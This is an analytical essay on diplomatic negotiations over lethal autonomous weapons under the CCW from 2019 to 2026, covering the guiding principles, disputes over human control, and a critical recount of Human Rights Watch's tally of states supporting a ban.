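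The two positions differ in practice only if a weapon can reliably meet those rules without human control. The United States gave the example of a vehicle's active protection system, which selects and destroys incoming projectiles faster than a person could. Many supporters of human control would reply that people control such a system by deciding where and when to switch it on. In such cases, the two sides disagree largely about what "control" means. The disagreement becomes substantive when a system operates for days over a wide area and attacks people, because the decision to switch it on then determines much less about who will be hit.

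Delegations also disagreed about whether people should be able to intervene after activating a weapon. Some argued that many weapons already in service do not allow this, and that every attack has a point after which nobody can stop it. A binding rule on "control" might have raised doubts about whether some of those weapons were permitted. That is a practical reason to prefer the word "judgement", since a person can exercise judgement before firing even if they have no influence afterwards.

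The final report used "human–machine interaction" as the general term and placed "elements of control and judgement" under it. The American delegation said it was open to discussing human control in the future. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Germany replied that they expected it to be a main subject in 2020.

### A first common basis or a substitute for action

In September 2019, the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of states led by France and Germany, issued a declaration on LAWS with the eleven principles attached. The states parties had not yet endorsed the principles, but the declaration encouraged states to promote them worldwide and expand them. It also called for the "clarification and development" of a framework for these weapons, although states at the August session had been unable to agree on the word "development".

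Moyes reported that the two governments presented this as a political declaration, which allowed them to argue that they had delivered what they proposed in 2017. The content was weaker because it no longer promised human control. The new declaration called for the weapons to be grounded in international law and "state-control", which an army could satisfy while letting a machine choose the targets.

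Supporters of the principles saw them as a beginning. The European Union wanted states to take them into account in national policy, and Gjorgjinski hoped to build a framework on them by 2021. The ICRC (2019), the Red Cross body that observes the talks, welcomed the addition of principle (c). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) reported in October that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed the principles but reminded states that they still had work to do to keep people in control of the use of force.

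Campaigners doubted that the principles would change anything. In June, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) asked what it could mean to "operationalize" them, and why states would discuss best practices for weapons that, according to the CCW, did not yet exist. After the November endorsement, Brehm (2019) objected in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* that the principles contain no shared purpose and do not commit states to any particular behaviour.

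The text supports the critics on this point, since a government could endorse all eleven principles without cancelling or altering any weapons programme. But the list was never meant to be the final product, as Moyes himself observed. Its introduction refers to "the continued work of the Group", and principles (i) and (j) give advice on future policy measures. Whether the list was a useful start depended on what states would build on it.

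### What states made of the principles in 2020

In 2020 governments answered Kārkliņš's request for their views on the principles. Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ Weapons*, counted 30 commentaries and working papers. Kārkliņš found six points in common:

- IHL applies to LAWS.
- The principles cover a weapon's whole life.
- States need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Legal reviews must take account of what is unusual about the technology.
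- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.
- States must still work out the type and extent of human "involvement or control" that the law requires.

The phrase "involvement or control" preserved the disagreement of the previous August.

Governments disagreed on whether the principles were finished. Finland and France considered them ready for use at the national level, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work and repeated its call for prohibitions and regulations. Germany, France's partner in the Alliance declaration, submitted a joint commentary with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. The nine states discussed combining prohibitions with positive duties and raised the possibility of limiting the types of target a system may attack.

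The United States drew very different conclusions from the same text. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it proposed that the group accept that commanders may lawfully use weapons to select and attack targets they did not know of when they activated the system. The commander would have to take feasible precautions and meet other conditions, for instance by confining the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective. Cuba, Panama, Portugal and the Non-Aligned Movement opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

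The United States also interpreted responsibility differently. It affirmed that states and individuals remain responsible when they use autonomous weapons, but added that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". This is a defensible account of existing law, and a commander who knowingly used an unreliable weapon could still have broken that law. States that feared an accountability gap were thinking of cases in which a well-tested weapon fails and kills civilians. People may then retain full responsibility for their decisions, as (b) requires, even though nobody may have committed a violation.

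The American commentary also went beyond the wording of other principles. Principle (j) protects "peaceful uses", but the United States also wanted "defensive or other beneficial purposes" to remain unhindered. The United States called the group "the appropriate multilateral forum", while principle (k) refers only to "an appropriate framework". It also listed reporting by consensus as one of the CCW's merits.

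Governments were closer together on practical measures. According to Minor, at least 14 commentaries mentioned limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and at least 14 mentioned technical safeguards, such as a means of recalling the weapon or making it destroy itself. The United States listed monitoring and self-destruction as possible precautions. Minor, who worked for Article 36, thought regulation could draw on such passages, but cautioned that the governments she cited did not necessarily support her proposals. An army can adopt a time limit as good practice in one operation and drop it in the next, which it could not do if the limit were law.

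According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), 56 of the 125 states parties attended the September 2020 session. Bruun recounts that they agreed human control should guide a future framework, as a means of complying with IHL rather than an end in itself. The United States could accept this without conceding that the law requires human control. Brazil and a largely European group still preferred the term "human control", while Britain and the United States now favoured "human–machine teaming". Russia did not attend, and no text adopted that year included the agreement.

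## How support for a ban reached thirty states, and what the count measures

The figure of 30 ban supporters comes from *Stopping Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch published on 10 August 2020. Wareham wrote the survey while coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so she was counting supporters she was also working to recruit. That is a reason to check the count, which is fairly easy because each country has its own entry with dates and quotations.

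### How Human Rights Watch counted

Wareham worked from public statements made since May 2013, when states first debated the subject at the UN Human Rights Council. She found 97 countries that had given their views in a multilateral forum. Of these, 44 first did so in 2013, and 81 had done so by the end of 2016.

Of the 97 states that had expressed a view, 85 were parties to the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, the convention's other 40 parties had expressed no view of their own. Half of these, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, attended at least one meeting on the subject but did not speak, and the other half attended none.

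A country could say little and still be counted as having views. In nine of the 97 entries, including those for Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine, Wareham noted that the country had not elaborated its views on the loss of human control. Most of the nine had only supported holding talks.

Wareham was stricter about ban supporters, counting a state only if it called for a ban itself and not just through its bloc. The clearest example is Benin, which spoke for the African states that wanted to ban weapons outside human control but is not even among the 97 because it never spoke for itself.

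### From one state to thirty

The dates in the country entries give the following growth.

| Date | New ban supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Pakistan | 1 |
| May 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See | 5 |
| April and November 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana, State of Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April and December 2016 | Algeria, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | 19 |
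| November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| April 2018 | Austria, China, Colombia, Djibouti | 26 |
| November 2018 | El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
| August 2019 | Jordan | 29 |
| October 2019 | Namibia | 30 |

Nineteen of the thirty states had called for a ban before the GGE first met. Support grew fastest in 2016, when ten states joined, five of them in December, the month the review conference created the GGE. Only eleven more joined from 2017 to 2019. The last, Namibia, made its call at the UN General Assembly and had never attended a CCW meeting on the subject.

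The slowdown does not necessarily mean the campaign was losing ground. The states easiest to persuade had probably declared their support early. From August 2018, a government could also support the proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for a treaty on human control without having to use the word "ban".

Half of the thirty states are in Latin America and eight are in Africa. Austria and the Holy See are the only European states, and none of the thirty belonged to NATO. Of the six countries that Human Rights Watch described as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, only China is on the list. Most ban supporters were giving up weapons they were unlikely to build soon, and some expected the weapons to be used against them. Ghana said in 2015 that those who favoured the weapons evidently believed that others would be the victims.

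### Doubtful cases among the thirty

China is the most obvious doubtful case because its proposed ban covered only use. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this limit in the survey and marked China "use only" in its press release, but still included it in the total. The organisation itself recommended that states prohibit development, production and use. China and Algeria count equally towards the thirty, although Algeria had asked in 2016 for a ban on everything from design and testing to transfer and use.

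Bolivia was on the list because of a single statement in April 2015, the only year it attended a CCW meeting on these weapons. It said that the right to life "should not be delegated to a machine", and had not commented since. China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban either. In practice, a state that had once called for a ban did not have to renew its support to stay on the list, so the total could rise even if some states lost interest.

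Colombia's inclusion is harder to explain. Its entry records a call in April 2018 for a treaty to retain meaningful human control, but no explicit call for a ban. Counting this is defensible, because Human Rights Watch defines a ban as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control. But by that reasoning Sri Lanka and Luxembourg also have a good claim, and Human Rights Watch counted neither. Sri Lanka proposed a binding framework in October 2019 with "meaningful human control as its central thrust", and Luxembourg asked in March 2019 for a binding duty to maintain human control. Colombia may have said more in 2018 than its entry reports, and a former Colombian president had endorsed a call by Nobel Peace laureates for a ban, but the entries alone do not justify counting Colombia and leaving out the other two.

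Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe supported a ban but were not parties to the CCW. Without these four, the total falls to 26 of the convention's 125 parties, or about a fifth. Egypt and Ghana had attended several of the Geneva meetings as observers.

The difference between 26 and 30 states had little practical effect within the CCW, where one objection can block a decision. It could matter more outside the CCW, where a group of willing states could write its own treaty, as others had done for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch mentioned both precedents, and Mexico had said in 2016 that negotiations need not take place in the CCW. Namibia could be a founding member of such a treaty like any other state. But if only these thirty states had joined, the treaty would have included one heavy investor in the technology, and that state wanted to keep developing it.

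### The states that wanted binding rules but were not on the list

At least three countries besides Sri Lanka and Luxembourg had asked for binding rules without being counted as ban supporters. South Africa had wanted an instrument to regulate the weapons since April 2018. Kazakhstan said in November 2017 that the need for a legally binding measure to prohibit or regulate them was "obvious". Zambia said in 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and called for treaty negotiations in November 2017.

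Leaving South Africa out of a count of support for a ban is correct, because regulation might permit some of these weapons. Kazakhstan left open both a ban and regulation. Zambia is closer to qualifying, since it wanted negotiators to consider a ban and then asked for the negotiations to be held.

A broader claim accompanied the survey. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2020) stated that most of the 97 countries had expressed a desire for a new treaty to retain human control, "including 30 that explicitly seek to ban fully autonomous weapons". The country entries do not support this if one counts only what each state said for itself. A majority of 97 is 49. The thirty ban supporters and the five states above make 35. A generous reader could add four more:

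- Liechtenstein, which wanted "binding standards" to keep a human part in decisions;
- Sierra Leone, which was interested in developing a legally binding instrument;
- San Marino, which called for new international standards;
- Indonesia, which delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's request for a binding instrument in 2019.

That makes 39. Meanwhile, more than twenty entries report that the country had not supported a ban or a new treaty.

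The claim is true if one attributes the Non-Aligned Movement's position to all its members among the 97. But the total would then include India, a member that thought negotiations premature, and Iran, which, according to its own entry, had not supported negotiating a ban treaty. Human Rights Watch excluded bloc statements from its list of thirty, but the press release seems to include them.

The survey has better support for its main finding, that the "vast majority" of states that had spoken regarded human decision-making, control or judgment as critical to whether a weapon is acceptable and lawful. That wording is broad enough to include several opponents of a treaty. Spain, for example, wanted all lethal weapons with some autonomy to be under meaningful human control, but had not supported a ban.

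### Pledges at home

In six countries that Human Rights Watch did not count, parliaments or ministers had gone further than the country's diplomats had in Geneva.

In 2018 Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2019 Belgian officials acknowledged that prohibiting the weapons would need international support, but they did not explicitly propose new law. In May 2019 the Dutch parliament called for a legally binding instrument on new weapons technologies, including autonomous weapons. The Dutch government had rejected a ban as "inexpedient and unfeasible", mainly because most AI comes from civilian developers. Under its policy, human control while programming a weapon could be enough, without control over the selection and attack of targets, so a treaty requiring human control in that sense might change very little.

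Two successive German coalition agreements committed the government to work towards a ban on weapons that lack human control, and Foreign Minister Heiko Maas called for a ban in September 2018. But German officials did not support treaty negotiations, and Germany continued to promote a political declaration with France. Maas's call was at least as broad as China's, yet Human Rights Watch counted China as supporting a ban and left Germany out. It apparently gave more weight to what German diplomats were prepared to negotiate than to what their minister said.

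Three more governments made promises in 2019. Finland's new coalition said in June that it would seek to ban weapons systems based on artificial intelligence. Read literally, that could cover far more than LAWS. In November two Swedish ministers, Ann Linde and Isabella Lövin, set up a committee to propose ways of achieving "an effective ban". In December Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts towards a ban. According to the survey, officials from none of the three countries had supported negotiating a treaty by August 2020.

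A promise to work towards a ban committed a government to little while Russia and the United States were blocking negotiations, because there was no treaty to sign. Some of these governments may also have believed that a treaty without the major military powers would not achieve much, and that a weaker text was the best available first step. The country entries do not show which motive applied. If all six governments had acted on the pledges, the count would have risen to 36 and included its first NATO members.

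### From the missed target of 2021 to the talks of 2026

States had committed to strive for results by the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the states parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft provisions while governments still disagreed about whether the result should be binding.

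The Netherlands chaired this work from 2024 and produced a "rolling text", a draft that it revised from session to session. By early September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had said they were willing to negotiate on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the convention's members. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair told the review conference's preparatory committee in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026).

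The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

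*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Geo News, also stated that the agreement left the question of legal force open. According to the report, around 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, was more positive. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a ministry statement that described the outcome as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and a significant step forward. Campaigners saw two more years of delay. Both assessments are reasonable, because the new mandate lets states work on an accord but does not guarantee that it will bind any state.

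### Why 98 and 30 are different measures

Halfway through the conference, the campaign, by then called Stop Killer Robots, announced its own figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure counts states that wanted a legally binding instrument of any kind, whereas the 30 counted in 2020 wanted a ban, so the two figures don't show that support for a ban more than tripled. South Africa's 2018 position, for example, would qualify for the later count but not the earlier one.

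Reports of the conference blurred this distinction. The article that Ziegler excerpted describes nearly 100 countries as favouring negotiations on a "legally binding ban", while Geo News refers to legally binding rules, which is closer to the campaign's own description.

Counts of support for an instrument also differ. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions, had recorded 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began. The CCW had only 128 parties, several of them opposed, so the 130 must include states outside the convention. The campaign's 98 probably reflects positions at the conference itself. The 76 states willing to negotiate from the rolling text are a third group, and some of them had not explicitly supported a binding instrument.

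The 98 is more fairly compared with the 35 to 39 states in the 2020 survey that had individually asked for new rules. Even that comparison may exaggerate the growth, because the campaign may have accepted group statements when it counted the 98. Automated Decision Research did so when it counted the 76, including a statement from the African states.

The positions of individual states are better evidence of change. Of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama already supported a ban in 2020, while Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand did not. In 2019 New Zealand's disarmament minister, Winston Peters, argued that international law already set limits on these weapons and planned to work with existing law, but by 2026 the country was asking for negotiations on new rules.
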